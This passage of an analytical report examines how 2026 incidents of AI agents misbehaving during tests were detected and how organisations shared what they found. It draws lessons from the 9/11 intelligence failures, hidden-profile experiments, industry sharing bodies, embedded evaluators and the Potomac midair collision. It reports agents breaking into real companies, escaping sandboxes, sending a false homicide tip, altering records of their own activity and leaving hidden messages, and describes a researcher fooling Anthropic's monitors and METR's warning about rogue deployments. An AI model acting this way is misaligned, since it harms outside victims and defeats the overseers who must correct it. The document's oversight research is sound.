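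AISI was somewhat lucky to detect the activity. It had no monitor watching the evaluation as it ran, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access, so ordinary web traffic might not have raised an alert. The agent triggered one by using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, where the project is hosted. Outsiders had also noticed part of the event, as one of the project's maintainers refused the code and a member of the public tested it safely. They had little reason to connect it with a government test, and AISI learned of the activity from its own alert.

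The cases at Google and Meta, and another at OpenAI, come from Irregular's test environment. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website, which happened to have the same name as a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google had not thought they required public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

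Meta's incident also became public through the press. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In both cases the developer probably knew before the reporters did, so the press sped up disclosure but not detection.

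Unlike the break-ins, the visa applications were made through public web forms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), models filed one application in May and another 19 in August. Anthropic found them by reviewing transcripts and told US officials in early October. It found the false tip to the Philadelphia police in the same reviews. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them about the tip.

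The August applications are more worrying because Anthropic had been searching its transcripts and tightening its monitoring since late July. It probably missed them because it was looking for agents that had escaped or gained internet access by mistake. The test behind the police tip involved visiting real websites, so internet access alone would not have looked wrong. To recognise the problem, a monitor would have had to judge whether filling in a particular form was acceptable.

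### Searches prompted by somebody else's disclosure

Most of these discoveries belong to one chain of events. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its transcripts. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular had not known about the misconfiguration before Anthropic's search. It notified OpenAI on 29 July and the other developers at about the same time. OpenAI thus learned of another incident of its own eight days after its announcement.

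Until then, nobody had noticed the fault in Irregular's environment, which had existed since at least January and led to nine known incidents at four developers. Any of the four could have found it by reading the right transcript, and Irregular could have done so by checking the connection. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side may have relied on the other to keep the environment closed.

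The same thing happened on public websites. Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), a running list of such events, includes an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public software repository. Three of the researchers who had investigated the wiki posts made the attack public in September. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites for similar activity and found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits appear to have started on 12 May, nearly five months before Wikimedia reported them.

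Disclosure arguably worked, since other organisations learned from it what to look for, and Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look. But routine monitoring had failed at every one of these organisations, and the timing of the discoveries depended on events elsewhere. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not realise that their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. If they had found out later, the misconfiguration at Irregular might have stayed in place longer.

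The content of a disclosure seems to matter too. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unidentified autonomous AI system had broken in, but Anthropic says it searched because of OpenAI's announcement five days later. A developer can easily assume that an unknown attacker has nothing to do with its own models, but when a rival admits that a test went wrong, the developer has a good reason to check its own tests.

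Besides disclosure, preparing for an outside review can expose gaps before the reviewers start work. Anthropic found the January incident because it was preparing to let METR examine its records, though AISI needed no outside prompt.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only incidents that somebody found. An organisation that searches thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't search, even if its agents behave better. Nobody can calculate from this list what share of all incidents each route finds.

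### Where the records are missing

Anthropic could correct its first search because it had kept the transcripts. Many deployers could not do the same. A business that uses an agent to answer customers or edit files may keep only the finished work, or may delete its logs after a few weeks to save money or protect privacy. If a monitor didn't flag the behaviour at the time, there may be nothing left to search. Even a deployer with good logs may have nobody to read them. AISI specialises in testing dangerous models and still had no live monitoring of its evaluation, so an ordinary business is unlikely to do better.

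The developer can fill this gap only in part. Anthropic's account of the larger search lists only kinds of transcript that come from its own internal work. For a customer's agent, the developer may hold the text that passed through its model, but it often won't know what the customer had allowed. A transcript of an agent deleting a database looks much the same whether or not the customer wanted it deleted.

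Openly downloadable models have no central record, because anyone with suitable computers can run one privately and its developer receives no transcripts. This privacy can be useful, as it was for Hugging Face's investigation in July, but it also means that nobody could do for an open model what Anthropic did for Claude. If a thousand users each saw the same fault once, the evidence would be spread across a thousand machines. The operators may also have modified their copies, so even a victim with good logs might not be able to tell which model was involved.

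Some records disappear because people clean up after an incident. PyPI removed the malicious package, the wiki's moderator deleted the lists of links, OpenAI's repair of its package service wiped the live message board, and AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there. Cleaning up was sensible, since leaving malware in a public repository would be dangerous. But later searches will find less unless someone saves a copy first, as OpenAI did. Some proposals would require organisations to preserve evidence. AISI also found that agents have sometimes altered the records of their own activity, so a surviving record may be misleading.

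## Why information stays inside one organisation

A surviving record helps other people only if its holder shares it. Organisations often fail to do so, even when everybody involved wants to prevent the same harm. The best-documented example is the failure of American agencies to share what they knew before 11 September 2001, when 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, reconstructed in its 2004 report who had held each piece of evidence and why it had not been shared.

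### What the agencies knew before September 11

In January 2000 the CIA, which gathers intelligence abroad, tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and knew he had a US visa. In March a cable reported that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but nobody acted on it. The unit's desk officers did not follow a case from start to finish, and the one who had dealt with the meeting had moved on to other work. The CIA did not put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the United States, about his visa.

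In January 2001 an informant who worked with both the CIA and the FBI recognised Khallad, an al-Qaeda member who had helped direct the bombing of the US warship *Cole*, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This made Mihdhar look considerably more dangerous. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI's agent on the scene could not read. That agent and the CIA officer were friends, so hostility between the agencies does not explain why the information wasn't shared. The officer may not have realised that the identification was important.

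On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, whom the commission calls "Jane", showed some of the photographs to the New York agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. They asked why anyone had been following these men. Jane had read intercepted communications that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, which the agents would have recognised from an earlier case. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she didn't mention them. "Dave", a CIA analyst at the same meeting, knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. Nobody asked him, and he didn't offer the information. He later told investigators that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

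The agencies connected these facts because an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, "Mary", reread the old cables in her free time. On 21 August she found the one about Hazmi's flight, and the next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. On 28 August, 14 days before the attacks, Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find him. She marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

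One of the *Cole* investigators read the request and wanted to join the search. Jane told him he couldn't because of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. She had misunderstood the rules. The agency that intercepted the communications had approved their release to him, and the *Cole* case already gave him grounds to look for Mihdhar. The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The commission believes a larger effort might have found the two men, who were using their real names, although the investigators would have needed luck. It also thinks detaining them could have derailed the plot.

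Two more pieces of evidence stayed inside the FBI. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo about the number of suspicious people attending flight schools in Arizona. He suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to such schools, and recommended listing the schools and discussing the theory with other intelligence agencies. The headquarters managers he addressed it to did not see the memo until after the attacks.

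In August the FBI's Minneapolis office investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but was paying to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agent on the case suspected a planned hijacking and wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. Headquarters thought there was too little evidence for a criminal warrant, and an intelligence warrant required proof that Moussaoui was working for a foreign power. Headquarters also stopped the agent from giving the aviation authority his full report, and its own summary for other agencies left out the agent's suspicion of a hijacking. The CIA's director received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" on 23 August, but he considered it the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House.

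The commission thinks the Phoenix memo would not have revealed the plot but might have made headquarters take Moussaoui more seriously a month later. Stronger evidence existed outside the FBI. After the attacks, a cooperating prisoner recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps, and British intelligence obtained similar information two days after the attacks. The commission thinks either would have been enough to get the search approved.

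Formal secrecy rules only partly explain why information stays inside one organisation. A real restriction stopped Jane in June, but in August she enforced one that did not apply. In other cases the obstacle was an unread memo, a belief that the matter belonged to another agency, or a question that nobody asked. Relaxing the rules would not have removed those obstacles.

### Reorganisation and its costs

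In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot, and she attributes the failures to organisational structures, cultures and career incentives left over from the Cold War. On her account, Dave behaved as his agency had taught him to, because an analyst could get into trouble for telling outsiders too much and had little to gain from sharing more.

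Many people had diagnosed the problems in American intelligence before the September 11 attacks. Zegart found that a dozen reports between 1991 and 2001 made 340 recommendations for improving it. The government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268. She argues that it did so little because agencies resist changing their routines, politicians gain little from reforms voters don't notice, and the American system of government gives opponents many chances to block a change.

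Richard Posner, then a federal judge, objected to the commission's main remedy, a director with authority over all the intelligence agencies. Congress created the post in December 2004. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argued that centralising intelligence puts more layers between the people who collect information and those who use it. He argued that it also discourages rival interpretations, so one mistaken assumption can spread through the whole system. He also thought hindsight had led the commission to exaggerate how preventable the attacks were.

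Moussaoui's case supports Posner, because it stalled at a central office that could overrule field agents who turned out to be right. Mihdhar's case fits Zegart better. Having several agencies helps only if they can examine the same evidence, and the FBI could not offer a rival interpretation of cables it had never seen. A single body that collects every AI incident report might repeat the problem in Moussaoui's case, while leaving each company to interpret its own records preserves the problem in Mihdhar's. Giving several groups access to the same reports would reduce both risks but make a leak more likely.

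### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Even people who are free to share information often fail to do so. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two candidates each had four of each. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A.

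Other groups received the same information divided among their members, so that no individual could see that A was the best candidate. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Each student saw all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. Together, the members of each group still had all the information, but only 24% of these groups chose A. Before the discussion, 25% of their members had preferred A, so talking did almost nothing to correct their views.

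Stasser and Titus explained the result partly by sampling, in which a fact is more likely to come up the more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, the fact comes up 76% of the time when all four members know it, but only 30% of the time when one does. If the right answer depends on three facts, each known to a different person, all three come up less than 3% of the time (0.3³). People also tend to argue for whatever they preferred at the start, and in a hidden profile most of them start with the wrong preference.

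Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more of the information that every member had than of the information that only one member had, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information. It made no difference whether they talked face to face or by computer, which suggests that a better messaging channel between companies may not be enough.

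These experiments probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers deliberately arranged the facts so that the shared ones were misleading. But they may also understate it, because the participants usually had no reason to keep secrets. At the New York meeting in June 2001, the agents knew about the facility, Jane knew that it was linked to Mihdhar, and Dave knew that Mihdhar could enter the country, but two of the three thought they were not allowed to share what they knew.

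Stasser and other colleagues later found that groups brought up more of the unshared facts when everybody knew which member was the expert on which candidate. In AI incidents, organisations often don't know who holds which evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days in July 2026 before they realised from the stolen credentials that they were investigating the same agents. Until then, neither knew that the other had matching evidence.

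### What holds AI companies back

A company that admits an incident may be giving evidence to a victim's lawyers or a regulator. Its own lawyers will often advise it to say little until it has established the facts, and by then most of the time in which a warning would be useful may have passed. Staff may also stay silent, much as Jane did, because they are unsure what they are allowed to disclose. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI safety, called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information.

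Trade secrets are another obstacle, because the transcript that best explains an agent's behaviour may also reveal how its developer trained it. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the material could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power.

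In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers tell governments, outside experts and one another about incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities, but share details of how they build and use their models only with governments. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

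Competition law makes companies cautious about talking to rivals. Passing on the record of a break-in carries little risk, but agreeing on a joint response may carry more. If several developers agreed to delay a product or stop a kind of training until they understood a fault, a competition authority could see that as an agreement to limit supply. Companies that fear this may avoid comparing their evidence.

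Reputation discourages the first company to speak in particular. Readers can easily mistake the developer that publishes the most incidents for the one with the worst models. Kolt and colleagues suggest a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute reports receive them. Suppose that each of n companies has one incident to report, that reporting costs a company c in legal risk and embarrassment, and that the report is worth b to each of the others. Under the rule, a company does better by taking part if

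(n − 1)b > c

Suppose each of six companies gains 1 from every report another company shares and loses 3 by sharing its own. If all six share, each ends up 2 ahead. A company that stayed silent while the others shared would end up 5 ahead, unless a reciprocity rule denied it their reports. But if a company would lose 10 by admitting an incident, it does better to keep the incident secret even under the rule, so reciprocity works worst for the most serious incidents. The rule also requires the others to notice that a company is withholding something. A developer could report minor faults all year and say nothing about an escaped agent.

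Sometimes a victim wants to warn the right company but doesn't know which one it is. Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public about its intruder in July because it could not tell that the agents were OpenAI's. Legal protection does not solve this problem, and it would not have helped inside OpenAI either. The leaders who handled the compromise of 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen, even though no lawsuit or competition authority prevented the groups from sharing information.

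### Sharing bodies and the law that protects them

The AI industry already has a channel for exchanging warnings. The Frontier Model Forum has six member companies, which its director, Meserole (2026), listed in testimony to Congress in June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

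- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model;
- "capabilities of concern", which include a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks or to act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that evade safeguards, and safety protocols, and that this has improved their safety work. This is encouraging, but it is the Forum's own assessment. An online commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone enforces it.

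The categories do not fit the incidents of 2026 well. They mainly cover outsiders attacking or misusing a model, but in July the agents attacked other people's computers without anyone asking them to. A member could report such an event as evidence of autonomy, but is not clearly expected to under the published description. Hugging Face and Irregular, the testing company with the faulty environment, are not members, so the Forum's channel does not include them.

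The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The plan set no date for opening the centre. Many industries have similar centres for cyber threats, and this one could help a power company recognise an attack that a bank had already seen. But the plan describes a centre for threats to infrastructure, so it might not cover a developer's report that its model had cheated on a test.

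The main American legal protection for this kind of exchange is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers voluntary sharing of cyber threat information among companies and with the federal government. The American Public Power Association notes that the Act gives limited protection from liability and competition law. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that it safeguards legal privilege and limits disclosure and regulatory use of the shared information. The Act would probably protect a developer that shared technical traces of an agent's break-in, but it is much less clear that it would cover a transcript in which a model deceives its user without attacking any computer.

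Companies also cannot be sure that the Act will remain in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. It lapsed again briefly at the end of January 2026, and a stopgap measure now extends it until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035, and some of them say AI threats make renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The obstacle is in the Senate, where committee chairman Rand Paul insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

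The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the lapses and short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can depend on the Act. That uncertainty can prevent some of the same information sharing that a ban would. In August 2001 the *Cole* investigator already had permission to search, but Jane kept him out because she believed he didn't.

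### Outsiders who see into several companies

An evaluator with access to several developers can compare their evidence without the developers having to share it with one another. METR attempted this in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they use those models themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox, inventing results or covering their tracks.

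According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the incidents came from companies' public reports, companies' private reports to METR, and cheating that METR had seen in its own tests. METR's online collection takes 24 incidents from public documents. If the 44 incidents belong to the same collection, the other 20 came from private reports or METR's tests, and nobody could have assembled the full set from published documents alone.

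METR rated each incident by how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and how much it had tried to deceive. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their instructions and tried to deceive to finish or appear to finish, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking extreme steps to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

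The report came out on 19 May, a week after OpenAI's agents started leaving each other messages and about a week before an OpenAI team noticed. METR had therefore described the general danger publicly before anyone is known to have recognised this case of it. But METR could not have told OpenAI's staff which service to check, because its information came from an earlier period. It also relied on the companies for private reports, which could not inform it of incidents the companies had overlooked or preferred not to mention.

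One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR notes that a current model would find this much harder because it has to reason in writing, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Someone testing only finished models from outside the company could not have discovered either fact.

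Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case, using the Hugging Face intrusion as its example. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, argues that examining a model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The timing argument is persuasive, but embedded evaluators would also need access to the right part of the company. In June, the evidence was with security staff handling an alert.

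Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026 and compared it to the way regulators station examiners in large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment and workspace. The team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to its members as they would to colleagues. With a similar instruction, "Dave" could have contributed more at the New York meeting of June 2001.

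Anthropic has given up the right to block METR from publishing its own conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This is a useful check because readers will at least know that something is missing. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

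OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

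Critics think the pilot falls short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Under this narrower scope, an evaluator assigned to review alignment tests for six weeks would have no particular reason to see an early warning like the 27 June alert, which reached the on-call security staff.

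METR is now inside two competing developers and may notice the same fault at both. If it has to redact a detail from a public report, it presumably cannot give that detail to the other company either. Its staff could then be in Dave's position, knowing the answer but not being allowed to share it. Unlike Dave, after seeing a fault at one company, they would know what to look for at the other and could ask to see the relevant records there without revealing why.

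## How a pattern is found in collected reports

An organisation can hold many reports of the same danger and still not recognise it. On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators then found thousands of earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport, in data that several organisations had been collecting for years.

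### The close encounters near Washington

A helicopter route along the Potomac River crossed the approach to one of the airport's runways. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, estimates that a helicopter flying at the route's maximum height over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

Airlines made 944,179 take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In that time there were 15,214 events in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the distances were less than 1,500 feet and 200 feet. Other records contained further evidence:

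| Record | Who could see it | What it contained | Why it gave no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar system that ranks encounters by risk | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); a data programme it shares with industry | The 15,214 events; 874 automatic risk reports for the area, June 2022 to May 2025 | Staff reviewed the risk reports one at a time |
| Radar record of flight paths | FAA | 348 encounters within 500 feet, 2018 to 2025 | The FAA used it mainly to study efficiency |
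| Pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines; the shared programme | 85 close calls, 2020 to 2024 | They were a small part of 16,116 reports about the airport |
| Controllers' reports | FAA; the shared programme | 116 close calls, 2011 to 2024 | The mandatory ones were among 172,518 reports |
| Cockpit collision alarms | Airlines; the shared programme | 78 orders to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | The system gives no such orders below 900 feet |
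| Army near-miss reports | Army | None near the airport | Pilots hardly used the reporting system |

The airline could see its pilots' reports and its own collision alarms, but not the radar data. The Army did not take part in the shared programme or ask the FAA for data. Only the FAA, which runs air traffic control, had access to nearly all the data, so a lack of sharing cannot fully explain why it missed the pattern.

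Part of the explanation is how FAA staff reviewed the evidence. Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told a Senate committee that they classified none of the 874 risk reports as near collisions. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look up pilots' voluntary reports. But two aircraft could pass very close without breaking a rule, because controllers often let helicopter pilots avoid airliners by eye. A reviewer might reasonably dismiss one such case, but thousands of them together would have shown how heavily the airport relied on pilots seeing each other, including at night. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process that included analysing encounters in bulk, but withdrew it for revision after three months and had not restored it nationally by the time of the final report.

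Comparing the airport with others could have been falsely reassuring. Near Washington, collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the systems stop issuing these instructions well above the height of the collision, which happened at about 278 feet, so the comparison left out the most dangerous part of the approach.

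The controllers in the airport's tower had recognised the danger without these statistics. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, and they made further proposals in later years. Members recalled that their superiors gave little explanation for not adopting the proposals. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for movements on the ground.

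The failure was therefore in judging and acting on the pattern as well as in finding it. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists as part of the probable cause the FAA's failure to regularly evaluate the available data and its failure to act on recommendations. Better analysis might still have helped the controllers, who could have backed their proposals with figures that were harder to dismiss.

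Hindsight makes these figures look clearer than they were. The radar counts do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight, and there were only 85 of the closest events, about one for every 11,000 take-offs and landings. But the FAA could still have seen, without predicting a collision, that encounters were concentrated in a few places, including the site of the accident.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. Helicopter operators had mostly been unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. In February 2026, over a year after the collision, Homendy said the FAA had still not produced a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026).

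### Comparing one group of reports with the rest

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive many reports of suspected side effects, but often don't know how many people took each drug without trouble. One method they use, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular side effect with the same share for all other drugs.

The method would work in the same way for AI models. Suppose that a collection of incident reports contains these numbers, which are invented:

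| | Unauthorised network access | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family A | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other models | c = 30 | d = 2,970 | 3,000 |

The formula is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Unauthorised network access makes up 6% of the reports on family A (12 of 200) and 1% of the reports on the others (30 of 3,000), a ratio of 6. If family A had the same share as the others, the analyst would expect two such reports instead of 12. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3.1 to 11.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

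Someone reading the reports one by one could easily miss this pattern, because the other models have more network reports in total. The calculation requires every report to name the model and describe the problem in comparable terms, but it doesn't require information about how the models work or how many people use them.

A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that family A is more dangerous. Reporting may be uneven, for example. Suppose that network access really accounts for 1% of faults in every model, but after a news story about family A, its users become six times as likely to report that fault as any other. The ratio would then be about 5.7, even though the models behave no differently.

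Duplicate reports can have a similar effect. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package that Anthropic's agent published, so one run could have generated 15 reports. If ten of the 12 reports on family A described the same event, the 12 would represent only three separate events among 191, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6.

The ratio also doesn't measure how often a fault occurs per task. Suppose that family A did 120 million tasks and all the other models together did 30 million. If people reported every case of unauthorised access, family A did it once in ten million tasks and the others once in a million. Family A would be ten times safer in this respect despite its ratio of 6. Network reports make up a large share of its total only because its users report so little else.

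A real danger can disappear from the ratio for the opposite reason. If family A's users also sent 1,000 complaints about rude answers, the same 12 network reports would be 1% of its total and the ratio would be 1. An analyst can reduce this problem by removing minor complaints before calculating the ratio, but somebody has to decide which complaints are minor.

The choice of groups also affects whether a pattern shows up. Sorting reports of the nine incidents from Irregular's test environment by model might have shown nothing unusual, since several companies' models behaved the same way, but sorting them by test environment would have put all nine together. An analyst can try many groupings, but some will produce high ratios by chance. With 40 model families and 25 types of fault there are 1,000 ratios, and about 25 would exceed the upper limit of a 95% range even if no family differed from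 the rest. How much suspicion a high ratio justifies also depends on how common the danger was to begin with.

### What other industries collect

No method of analysis can make up for reports that nobody submitted. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven features, each of which affects what an analyst can later find:

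| Feature | Options | Effect on finding a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | How candid the reports are |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Which accounts of an event the analyst can compare |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Whether related events end up in the same collection |
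| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss, harm | How many cases there are to compare |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Which events are missing |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Whether the analyst can ask the reporter questions |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Who else can look for the pattern |

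Wei and Heim found that reporting near misses is usually voluntary and often uses the same channel as reporting actual harm. They also found that researchers agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses. Reports also need enough detail about the circumstances, such as the exchange between the user and the system. A report with only the words "attempted unauthorised access" could be counted, but it would give an analyst little help in finding the cause.

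Collecting reports from more than one kind of witness also helps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and some added information about collisions the FAA already knew about. An AI developer's transcript and a victim's log could complement each other in the same way.

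A regulator that punishes mistakes has trouble learning about them, because a pilot who expects a fine has a good reason not to report one. The FAA had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its confidential reporting system for this reason. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them to penalise anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. A similar system for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so the design does not guarantee participation. Wei and Heim doubt that the design would transfer easily to AI, where competition is intense and there are almost no unions to help run such a programme.

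But a system without penalties gives up some useful pressure on companies. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that making companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Closing that loophole reduced consumers' complaints about data breaches by 13.1%.

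Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability. This would protect candour, but it would also split the evidence unless an analyst could see the reports in both systems. Some proposals would give that job to a central body.

Even when a very good reporting system collects warnings, people can fail to learn from them. NASA's system, which Wei and Heim call the gold standard for voluntary reporting, contained 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near Washington. In April 2024, nine months before an aeroplane and a helicopter collided there, a pilot reported flying about 300 feet above a helicopter and recommended better separation.

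### The public records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are two of the main public collections of AI incident reports. Members of the public submit alleged incidents to the first, and its editors decide which to publish. The OECD's monitor searches the web for news reports and classifies them automatically. Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm have occurred, but they mostly lack the internal evidence that would explain why.

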